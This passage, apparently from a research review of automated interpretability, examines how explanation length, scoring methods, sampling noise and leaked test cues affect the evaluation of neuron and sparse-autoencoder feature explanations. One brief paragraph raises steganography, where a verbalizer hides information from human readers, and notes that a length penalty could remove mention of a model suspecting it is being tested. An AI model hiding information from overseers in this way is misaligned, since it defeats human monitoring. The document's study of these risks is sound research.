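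| Han and colleagues (SAGE) | Features | Activations on test texts, judged by GPT-5 | All hypotheses are settled or turns run out, with at most three reviews | None in the printed prompts | Simulation score up from 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (FeatureExplainer) | Mostly features | Average rank on seven measures | The top hypothesis is stable, gains under 0.5 ranks and meets no new counterexamples, or the budget is spent | None in the ranking | A revision wins for 64% to 83% of features, with 80% expected by chance |
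| *From Input to Output* (DAFI) | Features | Three scores with pass marks | All pass, progress ends, or ten rounds are over | The prompt asks for a "concise" hypothesis | Input score up from 83% to 93% |
| He and colleagues (SAEExplainer) | Features | Highest activation on texts written from the explanation | Two rounds of DPO are over | None in the score or loss | Generative accuracy of 49%, against 27% for Neuronpedia |

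None of these six methods penalizes extra words in its score. Only DAFI's request for a concise hypothesis and the format of LINE's picture prompts encourage short explanations, and both are outside the score. A single request in a prompt does little to keep explanations short when the same search rewards exclusions round after round.

The stopping rule can indirectly limit how long explanations grow. DAFI stops searching as soon as an explanation reaches its pass marks, so if a feature can be described simply, its explanation has few chances to collect extra clauses. SAGE similarly stops working on each hypothesis once that hypothesis is accepted. A search with a fixed number of rounds or drafts continues even after it finds a good short explanation, and a longer one can replace it by scoring only slightly higher.

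The loops also mostly add to explanations, either with a condition when they find a counterexample or with another hypothesis when a feature has a second trigger. None of the papers describes a step that deletes a clause from the winning explanation and checks whether the score stays the same. LINE's summary step comes closest, but it tries to make the label more general, and the general label has to beat the specific ones on a score that favours specific labels.

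## Do longer free-text explanations score higher?

Most of the searches above lengthen an explanation when they revise it, on the assumption that added detail makes it more accurate. Few experiments have tested this assumption, which requires explaining the same features both briefly and at length. In the largest, explanations that were about 50% longer raised the scorer's accuracy from 57% to 60%.

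### Why comparing different features misleads

Figures in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) show the problem with the easier method, which is to collect many explanations and check whether the long ones score higher. Zhang and Wang explained sparse autoencoder features, scored the explanations with a ranking test, and sorted the features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of the total activation of all features. The table gives the average explanation length and score for five groups of features.

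| Features | Average length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Least dominant quarter, high-scoring | 22.1 words | 0.862 |
| Most dominant quarter, high-scoring | 22.3 words | 0.828 |
| Middle two quarters | 22.6 words | 0.682 |
| Least dominant quarter, low-scoring | 23.3 words | 0.558 |
| Most dominant quarter, low-scoring | 23.9 words | 0.425 |

Scores fall with every step up in length, but the explainer had the same instructions for every feature, so the small differences in length probably come from the features themselves. One high-scoring explanation describes commas that separate items in a list. One of the lowest-scoring describes XML markup and names several tags and attributes, including "minOccurs" and "maxOccurs". The XML feature takes more words to describe and is harder to predict, and cutting the list of tags from its explanation wouldn't make the feature as simple as the comma one.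 Zhang and Wang conclude that length doesn't predict how interpretable a feature is.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction and make longer explanations look better. An explainer that finds no pattern may write a short, vague phrase, which will score badly.

Comparing versions of one explanation doesn't always show the effect of length either. In work by He and colleagues, the explanation of the ships feature became longer and more accurate, but they had trained the explainer further between versions. To isolate length, an experiment has to keep the features, explainer, scorer and texts the same and change only how much the explainer may write.

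### Word budgets of 15, 30 and 60

Zhang and Wang ran such an experiment on 28 sparse autoencoders. They took 80 features from each, 20 from every quarter of the dominance ranking, or 2,240 in all. The explainer was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. For each feature, it was given the 20 texts that activated the feature most strongly, with the most active token in each pointed out, and it wrote one explanation under each of three length limits. The prompt allowed 15, 30 or 60 words, and the output was cut off at 40, 80 or 160 tokens respectively.

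The ranking test measures whether an explanation helps the scorer put new texts in order of activation:

1. The pipeline sorts the feature's texts by their highest activation and sets aside the 20 that the explainer read.
2. It forms three groups of 20 from the rest. The first two come from the upper half of the texts, and the first has the higher activations. The third comes from the bottom of the lower half and may include texts on which the feature doesn't fire.
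3. For each question, it draws one text from each group and highlights the most active token.
4. The scorer reads the explanation and the three texts, without their activations, and ranks the texts from strongest to weakest.

Each feature gets 20 questions. Strict ranking accuracy is the share of questions on which the scorer gets the whole order right. Three texts can be ordered in six ways, so guessing gives about 17%.

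| Words allowed | Average length | Strict accuracy | Most dominant quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.3% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.9% | 55.9% | 60.0% |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.2% | 56.6% | 61.4% |

The last two columns follow from the overall accuracy and the gap that Zhang and Wang report between the most dominant features and the rest.

Longer explanations scored slightly higher. An extra 12.4 words raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or little more than half a correct ranking across the 20 questions for each feature. Zhang and Wang call this a "modest general benefit" but give no confidence interval. Their intervals for the gap between dominant and other features imply a standard error of about half a percentage point for the overall rise, if features vary independently, so the difference between the shortest and longest budgets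 is probably real.

The explainer followed the word limits loosely. Its explanations averaged 23 words when the limit was 15 and 35 words when the limit was 60, so quadrupling the limit made them only about 50% longer. The experiment has no data on very short explanations, such as "days of the week", or on paragraph-length ones.

Some of the words also carry no information about the feature. One 18-word explanation begins "This feature in a sparse autoencoder detects patterns of" and mentions commas only after those nine words. If other explanations have similar openings, the amount of useful description may have grown by more than half.

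The token cut-offs also changed along with the instructions, which complicates the comparison. A limit of 40 tokens leaves little room for explanations that average 23 words, so some were probably cut off mid-sentence. Part of the gain between the first two budgets may therefore come from letting the explainer finish. This is less likely to explain the gain between the second and third, since explanations averaging 29 words fit easily into 80 tokens.

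### Which added words the ranking test rewards

The same gain might not appear with another score. In a separate test, Zhang and Wang invented 80 features with known rules. Each feature activated strongly on one kind of text, moderately on another, and not at all on a third. They wrote two explanations of comparable length for each feature. Both named the right triggers, but one swapped the strong and moderate triggers.

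The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A test in which the scorer predicted activations on a numerical scale did so for 67. Tests with yes-or-no answers, similar to detection and fuzzing, did so for at most 22, because both explanations apply to the same activating texts.

A phrase such as "most strongly for X, less so for Y" can therefore raise an explanation's score under ranking or simulation while hardly affecting its detection score. SAGE's remarks about "moderate activations" are an example.

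Conditions that narrow an explanation probably raise its score only slightly in the ranking test. Most texts in that test activate the feature, so a condition has few lookalikes to exclude, such as "stop the car" in the earlier example. A three-point rise in this test doesn't show whether the longer explanations were better at ruling out false positives, and they may have improved by more or less on a test with hard negatives.

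All 2,240 units were features, not neurons. The gain could be larger for neurons, because they often have several unrelated triggers and a longer explanation can cover more of them. But another 12 words might barely raise the score for a neuron with dozens of weak triggers.

### Dominant features did not catch up

The most dominant features scored lower than the rest under every word budget. Raising the budget above 15 words improved their scores about as much as it improved the others', so a shortage of words probably doesn't explain the gap. With 60 words allowed, they scored 56.6%, still below the 58.5% that the other features reached with 15.

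The gap was 4.5 points with a 15-word budget, 4.1 with 30 words and 4.8 with 60. The 95% confidence interval for how much it narrowed between 15 and 60 words is −2.5 to +1.9 points. The gap may therefore have narrowed slightly, but even a 1.9-point narrowing would have closed less than half of it.

Explanations of the dominant features were also slightly longer, by 0.8 words at the smallest budget and 1.1 at the middle one. Pooling the features at either budget would again link longer explanations to lower scores, even though allowing more words for the same features raised their scores.

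The explainer could have been too weak to use the extra words well. To check whether the gap between dominant and ordinary features depends on the models, Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable OpenAI model, write new explanations for features of six autoencoders. They also tried it as the scorer. Dominant features scored lower on average in all four combinations of explainer and scorer. The gap was 11.3 points with Mistral in both roles and 18.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol in both. The stronger model may have improved the explanations of ordinary features more than those of dominant ones.

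Zhang and Wang infer that dominant features are more polysemantic. A longer explanation could help with such features because it has room for a second and third trigger, but the explainer read only the 20 texts that activated each feature most strongly. If a feature's other triggers produce weaker activations, they were probably missing from those texts, so a longer explanation could not have included them.

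### Cutting explanations to ten words

A smaller experiment by van der Ben and colleagues shortened explanations instead. They were comparing two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer explanations. To check whether length was distorting the comparison, they repeated it with both explainers limited to ten words, rather than the one or two sentences the usual prompt asked for. Gemini Flash scored the explanations in both versions.

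The features came from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times its size. The table shows how the average scores changed under the ten-word limit.

| Score | Apertus-8B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Fell for both explainers | Little change |
| Detection | Fell, according to the text, but hardly changed, according to the figure caption | Little change |
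| Fuzzing | Little change | Little change |

The limit lowered simulation scores on Apertus-8B, but the paper contradicts itself on detection. The text reports that detection scores fell too, while the caption of the accompanying figure describes the effect on detection as minimal. The text doesn't give the size of either change.

That fall probably reflects lost content and not just different wording. Elsewhere in the study, the team had Gemini Flash reword each explanation three times without changing its meaning. On Apertus-8B, this changed the average simulation score by no more than 0.01.

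The unrestricted comparison also suggests that longer explanations score higher in simulation. On Apertus-8B, the wordier GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71 in simulation and Gemini Flash 0.67, while their detection scores were within 0.01 of each other. On Pythia-160M, their simulation scores differed by only about 0.01. The two explainers differ in more than length, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

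A likely reason that simulation suffered most is that it asks for more detail. Detection used each feature's ten strongest texts and ten random texts that didn't activate it. A short label for the topic is often enough to tell those apart. For simulation, the scorer also had to predict how strong each activation was, so a remark about a weaker trigger could help. (The paper defines simulation at the level of tokens, but its printed prompt asks for one number per text.)

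The flat fuzzing scores are weak evidence about length, since van der Ben and colleagues found fuzzing unreliable under every change they tried. It is also unclear why Pythia-160M was hardly affected. Perhaps a small model has simpler features that can be described in ten words, but the experiment didn't test this.

The two sets of explanations may not cover exactly the same features, because the team drew features at random for each experiment. The compute table for Apertus-8B lists two explainer runs, one with 1,780 model calls and the other with 2,550. If these are the unrestricted and ten-word runs, part of the fall could come from a different mix of features.

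This experiment also covers only features. A ten-word limit would probably harm explanations of polysemantic neurons more, because the explainer might have to leave out whole triggers. A test built from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly could easily fail to detect that loss. The experiment's results cannot be combined with Zhang and Wang's into one curve from 10 to 35 words, because the two experiments used different scores, explainers and models.

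### Asking for the simplest explanation

By contrast, the older paper *Disentangling Dense Embeddings* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to text embeddings, reported that performance rose when the prompt told the explainer to prefer the simplest explanation.

This needn't conflict with the results above, because asking for simplicity isn't the same as limiting length. Suppose a feature fires on the names of weekdays, and all the examples the explainer reads happen to be office emails. "Names of weekdays" and "names of weekdays in office emails about meetings" both fit the examples. An instruction to prefer the simplest explanation favours the first, which will also better predict where the feature fires in new texts, because the extra words in the second describe an accident of the sample.

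A word limit, unlike a preference for simplicity, can leave a wrong condition in place. An explainer that has already wrongly limited the feature to office emails can meet the word limit with "weekdays in office emails", which is short but still wrong. However, if the feature really did fire only in office emails, the preference for simplicity would remove a condition the explanation needs.

The observation dates from 2024, and explainers have improved a great deal since then. A current model may be less likely to mistake a coincidence in the sample for part of the pattern, so the instruction may help less. The same reasoning applies to neurons, but when a neuron has several real triggers, preferring one simple pattern could also make the explainer ignore the other triggers.

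### A length penalty on descriptions of whole activations

Natural language autoencoders provide more direct evidence that cutting many words from a text can do little harm. They describe in free text a model's whole activation vector, meaning all the numbers in its internal state at one token, rather than a single neuron or feature. One model, the verbalizer, writes the description, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

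The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real vector, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average over all vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Training begins with a supervised warm start. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, and a KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the way it wrote before. The standard reward does little to prevent useless words.

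In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained several natural language autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. All began from the same warm start, but the researcher subtracted a different penalty per token from each one's reward. The results below compare the two smallest penalties with no penalty.

| Penalty per token | Change in length | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −28% | +0.007 |
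| 0.002 | about −40% | −0.015 |

At the smaller penalty, the descriptions used over a quarter fewer tokens with no loss in reconstruction. FVE rose slightly, but a difference of that size could easily come from chance in training, so it isn't good evidence that shorter descriptions are better. The descriptions were still getting shorter when both runs ended at 250 steps, so further training might have removed more tokens.

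In smaller tests, the researcher also used two different penalties to continue training natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released, and the results were similar. In the samples the researcher read, the shorter descriptions looked like cut-down versions of the originals.

The verbalizer can save tokens either by saying the same thing more tersely, which loses no information, or by leaving statements out, which is harmless only if they were wrong or unimportant. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

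The researcher suggests that a small per-token penalty might also reduce spurious claims, since it discourages the verbalizer from including statements that don't help reconstruction. This is plausible but untested. The experiment measured how well the vectors could be rebuilt, and a false statement can remain if it helps with that. The experiment also didn't systematically check for steganography, in which the text carries information in a hidden code that the second model can use but a human reader can't.

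Larger penalties lowered FVE below its warm-start level. With the largest penalty, 0.03 per token, the verbalizer usually repeated only the last few words or the last token of the input text, and sometimes wrote nothing.

Repeating the last token makes sense under this reward, because the token reveals a lot about the vector. But the repetition is useless to readers, who already have the input text. They may care much more about whether the model suspects that it is being tested, for example. That suspicion might account for only a small part of the vector, in which case a length penalty would remove any mention of it from the explanation early.

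The same risk exists for neurons and features. A length penalty removes the details that add least to the score, which can include details the reader needs. In detection scoring with random negatives, conditions that narrow an explanation barely raise the score, so even a small penalty would remove them.

The percentages themselves don't apply to neurons. A description of a vector has to account for many things present at one token, and the test uses the same vector the verbalizer described. An explanation of a neuron has to predict one number on texts the explainer never saw, so it can fail by covering too many inputs or too few. Cutting a clause can therefore improve a neuron's explanation if the clause describes a coincidence in the examples, or ruin it if the clause names a major trigger.

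The experiment is most relevant to pipelines that train their explainer, such as SAEExplainer. The explanations in its published examples grew longer with training. If SAEExplainer behaves like the verbalizer, some of the added words may be unnecessary. Retraining it on the same features with a small length penalty would show how many.

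## Are score differences reliable enough to choose between explanations?

Zhang and Wang's longer explanations raised accuracy by about three points, averaged over 2,240 features, which is enough to make the average fairly precise. But a pipeline that chooses between a short and a long explanation of one feature can score them only on that feature's test texts, often 20 to 200. With so few texts, a three-point difference can easily come from chance.

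### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a scorer with a certain explanation would sort 80% of all possible texts correctly. On a random sample of n texts, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

where p is the true accuracy. At 80%, the standard error is 4 points with 100 texts and about 8 points with 24. Roughly two-thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the truth, so two tests of 24 texts could easily give the same explanation 72% and 88%.

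Picking the highest of several scores biases the result upward. Suppose a pipeline writes five explanations that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on its own sample of 100 texts. The highest of the five scores will on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 4.7 points, above the true accuracy. With 25 such explanations, the gap grows to 7.9 points, even though the winner is no more accurate.

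Testing all the explanations on the same texts reduces this error, because a hard sample then lowers every score without changing the ranking. Two explanations' scores can differ only because of texts that the scorer gets right with one explanation and wrong with the other. If this happens on a share d of n shared texts for two equally good explanations, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). With 100 shared texts and d at 10%, that is 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 points for separate samples. The highest-scoring of five such explanations would then appear about 2.6 points better than the others instead of 4.7. Sharing texts helps most when the explanations differ by a single clause, because the scorer will probably give the same answer on nearly every text.

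The winner's score is still too high, because the pipeline chose that explanation partly for doing well on those particular texts. To measure how good the winner is, the pipeline has to score it again on texts that weren't used to write, revise or select it. This takes little extra compute, since only one explanation needs the second test.

Noise also matters for a search's tolerance. Suppose a clause changes the scorer's answer on about 10 of 100 shared texts. If each change is equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, the clause is useless, but the measured score will usually change anyway. The table gives the approximate chance that a search accepts such a clause, and the chance that it accepts one whose true gain is three points.

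| Tolerance | Accepts a useless clause | Accepts a clause worth 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 79% |
| 3 points | 21% | 56% |
| 5 points | 8% | 32% |
| 7 points | 2% | 13% |

With a tolerance of one point, a search that tries a new clause every round will probably add several clauses that do nothing, and its score will rise each time. A tolerance of seven points keeps out nearly all of those, but it also rejects most clauses that help a little. Only a larger test avoids this trade-off. The pipeline would need nearly 900 shared texts to detect a true gain of three points 80% of the time, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

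### A bound for the best of many candidates

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how misleading it can be to pick the best-scoring concept from a fixed list to explain a neuron in a vision model. They treated this search as ordinary training in reverse, since it fits a human label to a neuron instead of fitting a network to a human label. This let them adapt standard results about how well a trained model's score carries over to new data.

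For accuracy, the result is as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's measured score differs from its true score by more than

r = √[ln(2m/δ) / 2n]

where m is the number of candidates and n is the number of randomly sampled inputs. The winner's true score is then at most 2r below that of the best candidate on the list. With five candidates, 100 inputs and δ at 5%, r is 16 points. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it is much wider than the typical errors above.

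The bound is more useful for comparing the effects of m and n. With 10,000 inputs, r is 2.3 points for a thousand single concepts and 3.5 points for a billion formulas. Allowing longer formulas greatly increases the number of candidates, but the bound grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. Using a hundredth of the inputs makes the bound ten times wider. So a search over long formulas can be reasonably safe if it has plenty of data, and a search over five short phrases can be unsafe if it has very little.

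Rare concepts weaken the guarantee for other statistics. The bound for AUC replaces n with nρ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If the concept appears in one image out of a thousand, 10,000 images count as only about 10. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy converged faster than four other statistics for both a common and a rare concept. Faster convergence doesn't make accuracy the right choice, since it failed both label tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Accuracy is steady on rare concepts partly because it hardly responds to whether an explanation gets them right.

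The bound requires randomly sampled inputs, so it doesn't cover the mix of top and random excerpts that simulation scoring uses. For free-text drafts, it applies only if the pipeline samples the test texts independently of the drafts.

Yan and colleagues also propose a bootstrap, which repeats the search on many resampled versions of the dataset. If different concepts score highest in different resamples, the researcher reports a set of possible labels instead of one. They give a procedure for building this set so that it contains the true concept with a chosen probability. If the set includes both a short and a long explanation, the data can't yet separate the two.

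### How much scores change on new samples

Sampling arithmetic assumes that the texts are the only source of noise. In practice, the scores also depend on the text collection, the explainer and the wording. Van der Ben and colleagues varied these one at a time for features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores:

- **Corpus:** they explained and scored each feature on four collections, namely the Pile (the autoencoders' training data), the web texts of C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub.
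- **Sample:** they took five random draws of 10 texts from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones, and wrote and scored a new explanation for each draw.
- **Explainer:** they compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini.
- **Paraphrase:** they scored the original explanation and three rewordings on the same texts.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. To summarise the results, the team used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

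ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score varies when the pipeline changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature's score stays the same. An ICC of 0 means two scores of the same feature are no more alike than scores of two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The team called values of at least 0.75 good, values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and lower values poor.

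| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Sample | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Scores were far more stable under paraphrase than under a new sample of examples. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Under paraphrase, the overlap was 28 to 44 times the chance level.

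One Pythia feature, number 2208, shows that the texts alone can cause score differences. Three of its five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those three draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The detection score was 0.65 every time, although with ten activating and ten non-activating texts, that score can only change in steps of about 0.05. Comparing the wording of explanations from different runs is therefore no substitute for repeating the test.

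A low ICC may partly reflect real differences between corpora rather than a faulty score. For example, the correct score for a feature that responds to code may differ on Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

The near-zero ICCs for simulation are also partly due to shifts in the average score between draws. The average simulation score over all Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Random choices made separately for each feature can't produce such a gap, because they would average out over more than 200 features. The five averages for Apertus followed almost the same pattern, from 0.46 to −0.13. This could be because each draw used the same random seed for every feature, and so took texts from the same places in each feature's ranking. Such a common shift lowers the ICC, although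 it wouldn't change which features rank highest. Without the shift, the ICC would still be low, at roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, based on the reported averages and spreads.

Averaging a feature's detection score over more draws would make it more reliable. If the errors in different draws are independent, the average would reach an ICC of 0.75 with 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating at least the random draw before interpreting any difference, and being cautious about scores with an ICC below 0.5.

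### What this implies for a choice between two explanations

The study measured whether a feature's score stays the same when scoring is repeated, not whether the better of two explanations still scores higher. Testing both explanations on the same texts avoids much of the sampling noise, because a difficult sample lowers both scores. The poor values in the second row of the table therefore make such comparisons look less reliable than they are.

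The high ICC values for paraphrase can overstate how reliable the scores are. The texts stayed the same in all four versions, so a feature that got an easy sample kept its advantage throughout, and the ICC counts that luck as a stable difference between features.

The reported ICCs and spreads imply that rewording alone changes a feature's score with a standard deviation of about 4 to 5 points for detection and 0.12 for simulation, on both models. If one explanation of a feature leads another by three points on a detection test of this size, the lead is smaller than the typical effect of rewording. A longer explanation is usually also worded differently, so a gain of this size isn't enough to show that the added content helped.

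Even these figures may be too low, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, and it may favor wording that it interprets easily. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, the ICC fell from 0.86 to 0.80 for simulation but rose from 0.82 to 0.87 for detection. Fuzzing had a much lower ICC under paraphrase, between 0.24 and 0.33, so its scores depend heavily on differences in wording that shouldn't matter. Purity had an ICC of 0.65 on Pythia.

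A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not remove a scorer's bias toward certain phrases. A pipeline could measure that bias by paraphrasing the short explanation several times and checking whether the long one scores higher than every version.

### Test data that gives away the answer

A large, stable score can still fail to distinguish between explanations if the scorer can get it without using the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that three clues in how pipelines build their test examples allow good predictions without the explanation.

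In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small, activating examples are 17 tokens long. The pipeline cuts most of them so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token, which it therefore marks. In non-activating examples, it almost never marks the middle token. Over 500 random features, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the explanation. The language models that originally scored these tests were given the explanation and reached 0.838.

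Non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average, and activating examples had 1.9. A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969. On a smaller set of newer tests for Gemma features, the middle-token rule was close to chance, but the count rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models. EleutherAI's current software has a similar flaw because it always marks the same position in a non-activating example.

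OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL neurons lists the five most strongly activating excerpts first. A baseline that uses only this order, predicting activity on every token of those five excerpts and none elsewhere, gets an average simulation score of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's predictions from the explanations scored 0.160.

Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. The middle-token rule's score of 0.979 depends on this reconstruction. If the marks in the non-activating examples were at random positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be statistically clear. The count rule doesn't depend on where the marks are.

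None of this proves that the original scorers used the clues. GPT-4 was never given the order of OpenAI's excerpts. The middle-token rule gives the wrong answer in only 16 fuzzing examples for each scorer, and the language models answered most of those correctly. But Chen didn't rule out that the models used the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on features where the count rule was also accurate.

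Such clues are more likely to hide differences between explanations than to create them, because they are the same for every explanation of a feature. If a scorer relied on them completely, the scores of a five-word explanation and a fifty-word one would differ only by noise.

A similar problem affects simulation scores even without a clue in the order. The correlation over all tokens splits into two parts:

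r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave every token its text's average activation would score exactly η. On the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160.

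So although simulation predicts activations for single tokens, a scorer can gain a lot by telling active texts from inactive ones. Chen gave GPT-4's explanations to another scorer, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, and about three-quarters of its lead over GPT-4 came from predicting differences between texts. Similarly, a clause that names the topic more clearly could raise a simulation score without helping anyone find the word that activates the neuron. Reporting r_w separately would show whether this had happened.

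### Blank explanations

The risk is greater when a pipeline trains its own scorer, as Choi and colleagues did for best-of-k selection. Chen trained a small text encoder on Neuronpedia's examples for 360 features to predict from an explanation which tokens activate the feature. On 100 features not used in training, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations.

Chen then removed the explanation in two ways. When the trained scorer received a blank explanation at test time, it kept only 12% of its score. The drop could mean that the scorer relied on the explanation, but it could also have occurred because training had included no blank explanations. When Chen trained the same encoder without explanations, it scored 0.438, or 83% of the full model's score, so most of the score was available from the examples alone.

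The full model also lost 63% of its score on 64-token passages of ordinary web text, which Chen cut at random places so that the position of the activation carried no information. A pipeline that trains a scorer should therefore train a second one without explanations and compare the two. Only the part of the score above that baseline can help to choose between a short and a long explanation.

Scorers can still distinguish the right explanations from those of other features without the position clue. On the web passages, Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. These results cover 49 features from one autoencoder, but they show that the explanations contain information about the features they describe.

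### Does the best explanation stay the best?

Chen also tested the choice between explanations directly, on the same 49 features. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for them, two for most features and three or four for the rest. Jev scored every explanation on Neuronpedia's stored snippets and again on the web passages.

The same explanation scored best on both sets for 36 features (73%), and the best-scoring explanation changed for the other 13. Random choices would have agreed on about 48% of features, so the agreement is better than chance but far from dependable.

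The 13 changes could have come from the clues in the stored snippets or from chance differences between samples. To check this, Chen split each set of texts in half many times and compared the winners of the two halves. The halves disagreed on 25% of features for the stored snippets and 31% for the web passages. Half of one set disagreed with half of the other on 29%, so switching to cleaner data changed the winner about as often as drawing another sample of the same kind. With about 25 snippets and ten passages per feature, the test was too small to show whether the clues change the ranking.

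The split-half result matters more for choosing an explanation. If every feature had two candidates and the halves were independent, disagreement on 25% of features would mean that a half picks the candidate favoured in the long run at most 85% of the time. For the web passages, the limit is 81%. Neuronpedia's candidates often come from different models or prompts, and two explanations that differ by one added clause would probably be harder to separate.

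Scores changed more consistently than rankings. Of the 105 explanations, 90 scored higher on the stored snippets. The two sets of examples differ in text length, the mix of active and inactive texts, and position clues, so the cause is unclear. Even so, a pipeline shouldn't compare a new, longer explanation's score with an old one's stored score unless both were tested on the same examples.

### Using agreement among explainers and scores

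When one score isn't enough to choose between explanations, a researcher can check whether several scores agree. *DECODE* describes a tool that does this for autoencoder features, using three explainers and three scores. It treats agreement among them as a sign of reliability and helps a person inspect the rest. Some of its categories for failed explanations also suggest what to add. For example, "Missed Syntax" means the explanation leaves out a shared word form, and "Missed Context" means it leaves out a shared topic or tone.

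The developers acknowledge that explainers can agree because they share a bias. Similarly, scores computed on the same texts can agree because one unrepresentative sample raised them all.

### Measuring interpretability without an explanation

EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposed a way to judge a feature without first writing an explanation, which separates the feature's faults from the explanation's. In intruder detection, a language model reads four texts that activate the feature and one that doesn't, with tokens highlighted in all five, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. The four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

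The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, and were right 65% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores. This is higher than the 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues found between human ratings and fuzzing, though in that comparison the people and the model did different tasks. The human scores here also have sampling error, because a person did 10 to 20 rounds per feature. At 65% accuracy, 15 rounds give a standard error of 12 points.

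A version that needs less compute uses a small encoder to check whether activating texts resemble one another more than they resemble other texts. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. Outside the strongest tenth of activations, it performed close to chance, probably because it compares whole texts and gives little weight to the highlighted token.

Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can state its meaning briefly, because people may recognise the pattern from examples. Their method is well suited to comparing autoencoders, since the explainer's prompt and word limit can't affect the result.

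But intruder detection doesn't supply a description, and it gives every explanation of a feature the same score, so it can't rank a short one against a long one or show how many words the feature needs. It can help researchers decide where to keep searching. If people find the intruder easily but the best explanation scores poorly in detection, the explanation misses a pattern, and revising it may be worth the effort. A low intruder score is harder to interpret because the feature may be noise, or its four texts may come from four different triggers, which a longer explanation could list.

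## How do examples, prompts and stopping rules shape what an explanation says?

An explainer gets information about a neuron or feature only from the texts in its input, and its prompt limits the descriptions it may give. The choice of texts and prompt determines much of an explanation's wording before the pipeline computes any score.

### Strong examples or a wider range

Paulo and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the 40 activating examples their explainer reads. They used the strongest activations, a random sample of all activations, or a fixed number from each part of the activation range. The table gives median scores over more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B.

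| Examples | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Spread over the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Wider sampling raised the fuzzing score by three or four points and the detection score by two. The embedding score fell, perhaps because explanations based on the strongest examples tend to name a single topic, which is what that score measures.

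These small differences reflect two opposite effects. With explanations based on the strongest examples, the scorer correctly rejected more non-activating texts but missed more activating ones, especially those with weak activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that testing only the strongest activations would hide this weakness.

The higher detection score may therefore reflect a more general explanation rather than a more accurate one. The test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, but the feature rarely activates in ordinary text. Suppose a specific explanation leads the scorer to accept 80% of activating texts and 5% of the others, and a broader one leads it to accept 90% and 10%. The broader explanation scores higher on the test, with 90% accuracy against 87.5%. But in 100,000 ordinary texts, 100 of which activate the feature, it would lead the scorer to correctly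 accept 10 more texts and wrongly accept about 5,000 more.

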